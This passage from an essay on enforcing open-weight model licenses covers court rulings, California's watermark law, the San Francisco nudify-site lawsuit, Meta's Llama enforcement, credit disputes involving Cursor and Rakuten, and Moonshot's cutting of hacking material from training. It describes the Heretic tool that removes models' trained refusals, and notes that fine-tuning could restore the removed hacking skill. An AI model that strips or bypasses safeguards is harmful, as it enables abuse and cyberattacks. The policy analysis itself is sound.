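The European Union has a separate database right, which lasts 15 years and protects substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data. It fits weights badly because a database must consist of independent items that a user can look up one by one, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's top court also held in 2004 that investment in creating data, as opposed to collecting existing data, does not count. The right belongs only to makers based in the EU, so it could help France's Mistral but not Meta or Alibaba.

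British law looks more promising because it protects some works that have no human author. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author, and protection lasts 50 years. A developer that organized a training run fits this description well. It would still have to show that a file of weights is a literary work and is original, which usually requires an author's own intellectual choices. In December 2024 the British government consulted on whether to abolish the protection.

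### The Beijing ruling on a copied model

China has gone furthest toward protecting a model's weights, and its courts did so without relying on copyright. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched an effect that turns a user's face into a manga character in real time. The company had trained the model behind it on drawings by its own artists, paired with corresponding real-life data. Seven weeks later the B612 app, operated by Yiruike, offered a very similar effect. Douyin's owner sued for more than 5 million yuan and won in the trial court. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on March 31, 2025, as National Law Review reported in *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025).

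The judges relied on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general rule against conduct that violates business ethics. They held that the model's structure and parameters were a competitive interest that the company had built at great expense, and that Yiruike had avoided the cost of data and training by taking them. The companies also competed for the same users.

The evidence in this case is useful to any developer that suspects copying. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) translates the official summary, which says the court considered whether Yiruike could have accessed Douyin's model, how closely the two models' structure and parameters matched, and whether Yiruike could prove that it had developed its own. The models were nearly identical, including in the data of their convolutional layers,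 which detect patterns in an image. Yiruike produced no adequate evidence of independent work, so the court found it highly probable that the company had used Douyin's model directly. The Supreme People's Court included the case in a list of typical cases in September 2025, which encourages other Chinese courts to decide similar disputes the same way.

The ruling is a limited precedent for open weights because Douyin had given nobody permission to use its model. A developer that publishes weights invites people to copy them, so it would have to show that breaking a license term is itself unethical competition. A rival might meet that test by ignoring a noncommercial clause or hiding the origin of its product. The ruling would not apply to a person who uses a model to harass a former colleague, because that person isn't competing with anyone. French courts offer businesses a similar remedy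 in parasitism, which Entr'ouvert used against Orange. In the United States, preemption would probably defeat an unfair competition claim on Douyin's facts.

### A license term that California requires

Legislators can also give force to a license term that may not be binding under private law. The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to build hidden marks into the images, video and audio their systems make, so that people can trace the content. It applies to systems with more than a million monthly users that are publicly accessible in the state. A 2025 amendment postponed the law's effective date from January 1, 2026 to August 2, 2026.

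According to the text that Henderson and Lemley quote, the Act also requires a provider that licenses its system to bind the licensee by contract to keep the system able to include the marks. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. State and local government lawyers can seek penalties of $5,000 per violation per day from the provider and an injunction against a licensee who keeps using the system.

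Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much for open weights, because developers have little reason to comply and the underlying license may be unenforceable. They are only partly right, because the licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute and a court could enforce it even if nobody owned the weights. Detection is the bigger difficulty. The 96 hours begin when the provider discovers the change, so a provider that never looks may never have to revoke the license. It is also unclear whether someone like Carl, who received an altered copy from a stranger, is a licensee at all.

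The 2025 amendment partly addresses this by extending the law to hosts. From January 1, 2027, a site that offers models for download may not knowingly make available a system that lacks the marks. The state can find a host far more easily than an anonymous fine-tuner, and the host can delete the file.

### *People v. Sol Ecom*

The most successful legal action against misuse of open models did not depend on a license. In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 popular websites that let users "undress" women and girls in ordinary photographs (San Francisco City Attorney, 2024). He brought the case, *People v. Sol Ecom*, on behalf of the people of California under state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child sexual abuse material, and under the state's Unfair Competition Law. People had built such tools by further training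 freely available image models on pornography, according to *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025).

No model developer was a party to the city's case, which avoided every problem in Henderson and Lemley's argument. The city did not need to own the weights, prove that anyone had accepted a license or show that it had lost money. Chiu's office also had lawyers with a reason to pursue the case. It began when two of them, both mothers of teenage daughters, read an article about girls who had been victims.

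The lawsuit has produced results slowly. One operator, Briver LLC, agreed to a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty, which the court approved on May 30, 2025. By then ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, with help from some domain registrars. In February 2026 Chiu told Indicator that his office had served eight defendants, two of whom had settled, and expected default judgments against at least three more (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). It was still trying to serve another. Eleven sites had shut down, at least in California.

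Distance and anonymity explain much of the delay. Fortune (2024) described sites based in Estonia, Serbia, Britain and elsewhere, with operators who are hard to identify. Chiu's office did not name some of the owners until it amended its complaint in March 2025, seven months after filing. A developer suing under a license would face the same obstacles and would lack the city's power to investigate.

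The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that legal experts warned the litigation could also bring First Amendment challenges. Henderson and Lemley think the Constitution probably does not protect the worst of these images, and they want legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, because voters can influence a statute but not a company's terms. Developers who want to restrict uses that remain lawful would still have only the license to rely on.

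Chiu has since moved on to the companies that distribute such tools. In July 2026 his office sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores, as Tate reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026).

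## Meta's enforcement of the Llama license

Developers have demanded that people obey their terms despite doubts about the legal basis. Meta has released its Llama language models since 2023, and has responded publicly to a leak of the first weights, a Chinese military research project and a group that published altered models. It sent notices to websites, made statements to the press and emailed a legal notice. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley had found no developer that had sought damages or an injunction, and no Meta lawsuit over Llama's terms had become public by early December 2026.

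### What the Llama 4 license requires

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) sets the terms for the newest Llama models. It lets users copy, change and redistribute the weights without payment. Users accept the terms by clicking a button or, according to the agreement, by using or distributing any part of the models. Anyone who distributes a Llama model, a derivative or a product containing either must include a copy of the agreement.

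The agreement also binds users to Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which forbids harassment and harmful discrimination, as the RAIL licenses do. It adds bans on military work, espionage, weapons development, spam and the operation of critical infrastructure. Users may not remove safety measures from the models or let others use Llama for any forbidden purpose.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how the company interprets some of these terms. An electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's power grid but may use it for unrelated work. Meta defines disinformation to include false information that misleads people unintentionally. But the policy lists disinformation under a ban on intentional deception, so an unintentional chatbot error would probably not be a breach.

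The main commercial restriction applies to companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Meta released a Llama version. These companies must ask for a separate license, which Meta can refuse. The count includes everyone who uses any product of the company or its affiliates, whether or not the product involves Llama. Meta applies this test once per version, so a company that passes 700 million later can keep using the models it already has. The rule first appeared in the Llama 2 license in July 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a little-noticed way of locking out rivals and discussed ByteDance, TikTok's owner, among the companies affected.

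This is probably the easiest term in the license to enforce. Few companies have that many users, their size is public knowledge, and their lawyers read licenses. Until Meta agrees, such a company is "not authorized to exercise any of the rights" in the agreement, and a court could easily read that wording as a condition. A company of that size can also comply without much difficulty, because it can train its own model or buy access to another one.

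Under the naming rule, a company that builds a product on Llama must display "Built with Llama" prominently, for instance in the first few sentences of the page announcing the product. Meta would not accept a mention on the last page of a long article. A developer who releases a model trained or improved with Llama must also begin the model's name with "Llama". This applies even if the developer used Llama only to generate training data, so the new model contains none of Meta's weights.

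Large American companies have followed the naming rule, as Nvidia did with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put its own name first in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, released in January 2025, and there is no public sign that Meta objected. Trademark law would be of little use to Meta here. The license lets users use the name "Llama" only to comply with the rule, which might help Meta against someone who misuses the name, but a developer who leaves the name out has not used the trademark.

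Meta also does not grant rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. Both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal. The exclusion depends on who the user is, not where the work happens, so an engineer in Paris may use Llama 4 for a Californian employer but not for a French one. The Californian company may sell the resulting product in France, and French customers may use it.

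Meta has few ways to find violations. It says it cannot see the inputs or outputs of downloaded models unless people send them to Meta or publish them. The acceptable use policy gives an email address for reporting violations and unlicensed uses. There is no public count of these reports, and no Meta enforcement action is known to have begun with one.

When Meta finds a breach, it may terminate the license, and the user must then delete the models. Version 2 of the GPL, by contrast, ends automatically with the first breach. A Llama user can therefore argue that the permission lasted until Meta withdrew it. The agreement offers no grace period for fixing a breach, unlike version 3 of the GPL and version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licenses. The only automatic termination protects Meta itself, since users who sue it claiming that Llama infringes their rights lose the license on the day they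 file.

All disputes under the license go to California courts, which helps Meta by letting it sue close to home. But federal courts there follow the Ninth Circuit's decision in MDY v. Blizzard, a case about video game bots. That ruling would make it hard to treat most forbidden uses as copyright infringement.

### The leak of the first weights

None of these terms existed when Meta announced the first LLaMA models in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a license limited to noncommercial research. On March 3 somebody posted a link on 4chan to a torrent of the weights. According to Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*, on March 6 Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and Hugging Face complied. On March 20 Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the weights from another site. GitHub removed the script the next day.

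The GitHub notice was based on copyright. Meta (2023) asked the site to cut off access to the material, confirm the removal in writing and take "appropriate actions" against the account holder under GitHub's own rules. The sender stated under penalty of perjury that it was authorized to act for the owner of the rights. It needed only a good-faith belief that the use was unauthorized, so Meta did not have to show that copyright protects weights.

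Someone who disputes a takedown notice can send a counter-notice, and the host will normally restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Most people who share a file for free have no reason to invite a lawsuit from Meta. GitHub had no reason to resist either, because prompt removal protects it from damages.

The torrent stayed available because everyone who had downloaded it had a copy that no single company could delete. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had the smallest model running on an ordinary laptop. Wikipedia reports that some people feared the leak would lead to more sophisticated spam, while others welcomed models that anybody could run cheaply. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, compared LLaMA to Stable Diffusion, whose open release had quickly led to many tools.

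Meta's notices probably made the weights harder to find for people who did not use torrents. But the notices could not restore the research-only license, since people who had never applied to Meta already had the files. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to nearly everyone, including most businesses, which left little reason to look for the leaked version.

### A Chinese military chatbot and an exception for the Pentagon

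On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a chatbot called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. Their paper described a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. It reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how the researchers had measured this. Reuters could not establish whether the army used the chatbot.

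Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorized and contrary to the acceptable use policy. Meta also played down the importance of one outdated model, citing how much China was spending on its own AI.

Meta announced no further step, and it had few options. The researchers were in China, where a judgment from a California court would have little effect. Removing the paper that described their chatbot from a website would not have removed the chatbot itself. Meta also could not withdraw the weights the researchers already had. The policy did let Meta disown the use, which had some value because its critics in Washington wanted to restrict open weights.

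Meta had already cited its acceptable use policy as one of its safeguards in that debate, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The agency, part of the US Commerce Department, had asked in early 2024 whether the government should restrict models with published weights. In July it recommended against restrictions for the time being but urged the government to monitor the risks. The Reuters report three months later described the kind of use that worried supporters of restrictions, and the policy had not prevented it.

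On November 4, three days after the report, Meta said it would make Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Startup Daily's *Meta ignores its own policy to let the military use its AI* noted that the decision appeared to contradict the company's list of forbidden uses and argued that it created a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. Meta later extended the permission to several allied governments.

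Meta kept the ban on military use in its policy, including the Llama 4 version published five months later. It invites government agencies and their partners to request exceptions, which it considers case by case. The owner of a work may give one user permission that it denies to others. Douglas Crockford did this when he gave IBM permission to use JSLint for evil, which the JSLint license prohibits.

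The ban may therefore have had more effect on the American military than on the Chinese one. A contractor such as Lockheed Martin has lawyers, government auditors and a reputation to protect, so it needed Meta's permission to build safely on Llama. The Chinese researchers used the model without asking. The evidence is indirect, because no contractor has said publicly that the clause held it back. But Meta would hardly have needed to announce an exception if American agencies had been ignoring the ban.

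### The legal notice to the Heretic project

The Heretic Free Software Project, a small group of hobbyists, publishes a program that removes a model's trained refusals, along with models altered in this way. In May 2026 a service provider representing Meta sent the project a formal notice, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the notice arrived by email. The project removed all Llama derivatives from the model repositories it controlled.

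In a sarcastic statement, the maintainer, who uses the name p-e-w and signed as "Chief Heretic", announced that the project was "recanting" its Llama models. The maintainer congratulated Meta on having one of the 200 best language models, behind 168 others from 23 competitors on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and mentioned the lawsuits and investigations Meta faces over how it created Llama.

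Both accounts of the notice summarize the project's statement, and AI Productivity reported that the specific legal claims had not been fully disclosed. The ban on removing safety measures is the clause that most obviously fits, and Meta's Llama 3.2 policy also included it. If the project downloaded the weights from an official page, it probably clicked to accept that policy, which would give Meta a contract claim. Meta could also have claimed copyright in the weights, as it did in its 2023 notice to GitHub. Trademark law is another possibility if the altered models carried the Llama name.

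The choice of ground would matter in court, but it made little difference to the project's decision. Suppose that defending a lawsuit in California costs $100,000 and that the project has an 80% chance of winning. If losing would mean paying $150,000, the expected cost of fighting is:

*$100,000 + 20% × $150,000 = $130,000*

These figures are illustrative. Even if it were certain to win, the project would probably have to pay most of the $100,000. It lost almost nothing by deleting the files, especially since it thought little of Llama and Meta was not stopping it from publishing altered versions of other developers' open-weight models. A weak claim can therefore be enough to get material removed when the recipient earns nothing from it and cannot afford a lawyer.

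The notice did not end the program, which works on other developers' models and contains none of Meta's weights. It also did not cover Llama derivatives that other people had made with the program and uploaded to their own accounts. In July, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models, from Meta and other developers, whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still on Hugging Face in November, though it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks.

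After the notice, the Heretic Project began making itself harder to shut down. In a GitHub discussion, it graded how well each part of its work would survive losing a provider. It gave its worst grade to access to models, because nearly all of them were on Hugging Face, though a few people had copied some to ModelScope, a Chinese site. It gave its community the same grade because it depended on GitHub and Discord, two American services. Only one person could change the code. The project has since opened a second chat service and put its releases on a peer-to-peer network that does not depend on a single host.

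The project also announced an official mirror on Codeberg, a code-hosting site in Germany. German courts can act quickly on copyright claims, and they granted Harald Welte injunctions against device makers within days, but the mirror holds the project's own code, to which Meta has no obvious claim. The mirror protects the program if GitHub closes the project's account, but does nothing for the Llama derivatives that the project deleted.

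### Whom Meta could reach

The results depended largely on whether Meta could contact someone who controlled the material and had little to gain by keeping it.

| | Leaked weights, 2023 | Chinese military research, 2024 | Heretic project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom Meta could reach | Hugging Face and GitHub | Nobody who would comply | The project's maintainer |
| What Meta asked for | Removal, written confirmation and action against the GitHub account holder | Nothing in public; it called the use unauthorized | Removal of the Llama derivatives |
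| What changed | Copies and a script disappeared from two sites | Nothing for the researchers; US defense agencies received permission | The project deleted its Llama derivatives and spread its work across more hosts |
| What stayed available | The torrent | The chatbot and the weights it came from | The program, and derivatives in other people's accounts |

Hosts responded to Meta's notices within a day or so in 2023, and the Heretic project gave in without a lawsuit. These results were better than most GPL enforcers got from a first letter, but narrower. A device maker that complied with the GPL changed every unit it sold from then on, whereas Meta's notices got particular files removed while other copies of the same or similar models remained easy to find.

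Meta could see the material in all three cases because somebody had posted a link on a message board, published a research paper, or uploaded a set of models. No public case concerns a person who used Llama privately to harass someone or run a scam, although such uses break the policy just as clearly. Three cases are a minimum, because the record includes only disputes that one side made public. Meta may also have sent letters to people who quietly deleted their models, or settled commercial disputes in private.

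The Heretic notice may have been part of a wider effort. Meta used an outside service provider, and such companies can send many letters cheaply, as the services that search for photographers' pictures do. But if Meta ran a broad campaign against altered Llama models, few of the people affected have spoken about it, and thousands of altered models from various developers were still online in the autumn.

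### Muse and Meta's reasons to enforce

Meta has meanwhile moved its main development work from Llama to a new family of models called Muse, which began as closed models that people could use only through Meta. On October 15, 2026, it released the weights of one of them, Muse Spark Open (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The most capable Muse model, Muse Wonder, remains closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

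Meta can cut off a user who breaks the rules of a closed model. Keeping its best model, Muse Wonder, closed also means Meta loses less when someone violates Llama's license, because a company that hides its use of an old Llama model takes little business from Muse Wonder. By the Heretic project's count, Llama already trailed models from 23 competitors.

The open Muse model gives Meta new license terms to enforce. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. Meta therefore expects some users to pay or ask permission, and it loses money if they do neither. Entr'ouvert eventually won a claim for this kind of loss against Orange.

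The model's size should help Meta find some of these violations. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and even with software that Meta and Apple optimized for it, running it at home takes two high-end Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most users will probably rent access from a hosting company, and Meta named seven that offered the model on the first day. These companies know their customers and can close their accounts. Meta can also put pressure on a host that ignores the license, since a hosting business has public prices and a reputation with other developers. Meta had no comparable way to control use of the early Llama models, some of which run on a laptop. A company with its own servers could still run Muse Spark Open without telling anyone.

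Meta also has a stronger public reason to object when people remove Muse Spark Open's safeguards. It gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and says the model met the release thresholds of its own risk framework. A copy without that training no longer matches the model Meta tested. Meta could send more notices like the one it sent to Heretic, but the project has since prepared for them.

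Meta may find it harder to complain about military use abroad. Kitson reports that Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and regards foreign adoption as a good outcome. A civilian company in Shanghai and an army institute in Beijing can download the same file, and Meta cannot tell which of them is running it.

European law gives Meta a reason to drop restrictions on its smaller models. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat limits based on a company's number of users as incompatible with the exemption, so the 700 million threshold would disqualify a Llama model. In August 2026 Meta released Glimmer, a Muse model with 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. The much larger Muse Spark Open has restrictive terms, but it would probably count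 as a systemic risk and be ineligible for the exemption under any license. This may help explain why Meta licensed the two models differently, though the company has not given it as the reason.

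## Moonshot's Kimi models: a credit clause in Cursor and limits built into training

Meta's notices worked on people who lost little by deleting a file, but a company that has built a product on someone else's weights has much more to lose. In March 2026 developers caught two such companies presenting a model as their own without naming the model it was built on. Both companies responded within days, without a lawsuit. One of the original models came from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models and asks large users to credit it. Moonshot later took a different approach to misuse by removing hacking material from a model's training.

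### The credit clause and Composer 2

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT License with one added paragraph, which it had introduced with Kimi K2 in July 2025. The K2 version, quoted in Willison (2026), covers commercial products that use the model or "any derivative works thereof" and have over 100 million monthly users or over $20 million in monthly revenue. Companies offering such products must "prominently display" the model's name "on the user interface". Llama's naming rule, by contrast, applies to companies of every size.

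Cursor is an AI code editor made by the American company Anysphere. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model, with a blog post that did not mention Kimi. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer called Fynn then noticed an internal name in responses from Cursor's API and posted it on X. Recording Law's *What Model Is Cursor's Composer 2.0?* (2026) gives the name as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part identifies Kimi K2.5, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

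BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that a Moonshot team led by Du Yulun tested Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads, and found it identical to Kimi's. The team then reportedly questioned Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell in public about the license and payment. BestHub is a weak source, and it wrongly calls another Cursor executive a co-founder. Recording Law, also weak, reports that Moonshot employees confirmed Composer 2's connection to Kimi and later deleted their posts. An identical tokenizer suggests a shared origin but does not prove it, because a company can reuse a tokenizer and train its own weights.

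The company's official account was friendlier. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on March 20, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided "the foundation". It also said Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor then confirmed the model's origin. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The license's clause covers derivative works however much training someone adds, so this is no defense, though it may explain why Cursor considered the model its own.

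### Did Cursor break the license?

Cursor was almost certainly large enough for the clause to apply. Anysphere had announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. That is more than $83 million a month, about four times the threshold. BestHub instead compares the threshold with Anysphere's $29.3 billion valuation, which the clause doesn't mention.

Whether Cursor owed the credit depends on the commercial agreement. An owner can waive a term of its public license for a particular customer, as Douglas Crockford did for IBM. If Fireworks or Cursor negotiated separate terms, those terms may have replaced the credit clause or repeated it. Neither Moonshot nor Cursor has published the agreement, and Moonshot's official statement did not accuse Cursor of a breach. If BestHub reported the employees' questions accurately, some people at Moonshot may not have known about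 the agreement.

Particle.news reported that Aman Sanger, another co-founder, acknowledged that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi and promised that future announcements would be clearer about origins. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, also built on Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, named the base model in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an article published on launch day, so outsiders did not have to uncover it again.

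Sanger's promise fell short of the clause, which requires the name in the product itself. A label in the editor would reach every programmer who uses it, including those who don't follow AI news and wouldn't see a blog post. Cursor disclosed the model's origin under public pressure, but there is no sign that it added the label.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

On March 17, 2026, the Japanese internet company Rakuten announced Rakuten AI 3.0, a model of roughly 700 billion parameters. It advertised the model as Japan's largest and said the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had supported it, according to BestHub's *Japan’s ‘Self‑Developed’ 700B AI Model*. Within hours, developers opened the configuration file that Rakuten had uploaded to Hugging Face with the weights.

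The file listed the model's type as "deepseek_v3", after a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported that its 61 layers and other settings also matched DeepSeek V3 exactly. The advertised size was DeepSeek's 671 billion parameters, rounded up. The matching settings show that the two models have the same design, but they don't prove KOCPC's claim that the model is a repackaged DeepSeek V3. Rakuten says it also added its own bilingual data, engineering and research.

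DeepSeek V3's MIT License allows nearly everything Rakuten did, including building on the model without payment and releasing the result under another license. It only requires that "all copies or substantial portions of the Software" include the copyright notice and license text, a standard wording reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License*. Rakuten had deleted the license file, and KOCPC reported accusations of "license laundering".

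Rakuten corrected this by adding a NOTICE file, the usual place for credits in projects under Apache 2.0, the license Rakuten had chosen for its model. The weights didn't change. Rakuten's description on the model's page credits "the open-source community" without naming DeepSeek, so readers have to open the files to learn which company built the original.

### Why missing credit is easier to police than harmful use

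The people who exposed Cursor and Rakuten owned no rights in the models and had no standing to sue, but they could publish their evidence and let reporters and customers react. They could do this without settling whether copyright protects weights or whether anyone had accepted a contract.

They could find the evidence because the breach was in something the companies had published. Anysphere could have hidden it by changing one internal name before launch, but Rakuten could not easily have removed the reference to DeepSeek's design, because the software that loads a model reads the configuration file to find out how to run it. By contrast, if someone uses a model to write a scam email, neither the email nor the model's files record that the model wrote it.

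Both companies also had reputations to protect. They had presented the models as their own achievements, Rakuten with government support, so the omission was embarrassing and newsworthy. Fynn and the developers who opened Rakuten's file could expect attention for their discovery. A scammer, by contrast, has no public reputation as a developer.

Giving credit is cheap, but not always as cheap as a line of text. Some American customers may hesitate to buy a tool that displays the name of a Chinese model. Suppose a company earns $83 million a month and the label drives away 1% of that revenue. It loses:

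*$83 million × 1% × 12 months = about $10 million a year*

The 1% is illustrative, and Cursor has not given this as its reason, but the example shows why a company that has admitted an omission may still prefer a correction in a blog post to a permanent label. Rakuten lost almost nothing by fixing its omission because the MIT License requires notices in the files, where few customers look.

Exposure also depends on someone being curious enough to look. Fynn was examining a widely used product just after its launch. A company that used Kimi in an ordinary accounting program without disclosing it would attract much less attention, and the known cases don't show how many companies nobody checked.

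### The stricter Kimi K3 license

Moonshot published the weights of its next flagship, Kimi K3, in July 2026 under a license that adds a commercial restriction to the credit requirement. Under the license, posted on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, a company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group earns more than $20 million over any 12 months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The display clause keeps the same thresholds, but the license now lists it among the conditions of the permission. That wording would help Moonshot argue that a missing label is copyright infringement, as in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, if copyright protects the weights.

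Neither requirement applies to a company's internal use or to anyone who reaches the model through Moonshot's own products or "certified inference partners". A company in Cursor's position would therefore not have to display a label for K3 if its host were certified. Moonshot would instead deal with the host, which knows who its customers are.

The revenue test counts everything the group earns, not just its income from Kimi. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares a startup that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling model access with a cloud company that earns $10 billion and has just begun to offer K3. Only the cloud company needs an agreement. Huxiu reported in August that Moonshot was negotiating with companies including DigitalOcean and Microsoft for a revenue share of up to 30%, but had no significant confirmed income from such deals.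 The clause had given Moonshot a way to start negotiations, but it was too early to tell how much revenue they would produce.

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has its own license, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists as "kimi-k3.1-pro". The terms are probably close to K3's, since Moonshot built the model from K3 and released the weights just over three months later.

The K3 license requires users to obey applicable laws but does not list forbidden uses. That requirement adds little protection against criminal hackers, who are already breaking the law.

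### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and had put its weights on Hugging Face by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company said it had reduced the model's ability to attack computer systems, amid growing fear that autonomous AI could accelerate hacking. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do.

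Moonshot removed the material only from the later stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean forum's summary of the company's announcement, reports that Moonshot started from the same base model as K3 and did not repeat pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The cuts applied to mid-training, a later stage with more selective data, and to the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. They did not remove whatever the base model had already learned about computer security.

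Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The first column of figures comes from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The second gives the calculated chance that an attacker who tries three different flaws would succeed with at least one, assuming that each attempt is independent and as hard as the average test task.

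| Model | Tasks solved | Chance of at least one success in three |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 70% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 99.9% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. The cuts would barely hinder an attacker who can try several flaws.

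Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that can find and fix a fault in a large program has learned much of what it needs to exploit one. Removing more of this ability might have made the model worse at programming and lost Moonshot some customers.

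The cuts did meet Moonshot's narrower goal. K3.1 Pro scored almost five points below DeepSeek's model on the test. Without the cuts, it would have scored almost five points above and given attackers something better than they could already download. This kind of restraint depends on what competitors release, because a developer that only avoids setting a new record can go further each time a competitor sets one.

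A license ban on hacking would have left the full 90.5% in every copy and relied on users to obey. Removing the training material affects every copy, including those that strangers pass on without a license, and nobody has to detect a breach or sue. Refusals trained into models offer less protection. The British and American government AI institutes tested K3 and found that its safeguards did not block work on exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even where refusals work, a program like Heretic can remove them, but it cannot teach a model something it never learned.

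But unlike a license, filtered training cannot distinguish between purposes. A security company hired to find weaknesses in its clients' systems by attacking them gets the same reduced model as a criminal. Either could train the model further on hacking material to restore what Moonshot left out. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so this would take far more computing power than most individuals have, though a criminal group or a government could rent it.

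## What happens to license terms when models are fine-tuned and reused

Moonshot's training cuts affect every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but license terms reach later users only if each person who shares a model or builds on it includes them. License drift is the loss or replacement of those terms. Between August 2025 and February 2026, researchers published three large audits of license drift, covering models on Hugging Face and programs on GitHub that use them. The most striking results suggest that hardly anyone keeps restrictive terms, but the audits counted labels and files, and some counts include programs that probably broke no license.

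### From a model to its derivatives

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses public data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to build family trees, which is possible because many uploaders name the parent model. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants in a tree of five generations. The child's license label differed from the parent's in 14.98% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs that could be compared.

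Most of the license changes went in one direction. For each pair of common licenses, Laufer and colleagues checked which one more often replaced the other, then looked for a single ranking that fit the results. The best ranking fit 132 of 140 pairs and 84% of the individual changes. Google's Gemma license and two Llama licenses ranked at the top, which means uploaders tended to replace them. The Gemma license bans sexually explicit content and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the agreement. Its most common replacements were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such terms. Other uploaders replaced a noncommercial Creative Commons license with MIT or with a Creative Commons license that allows commercial use.

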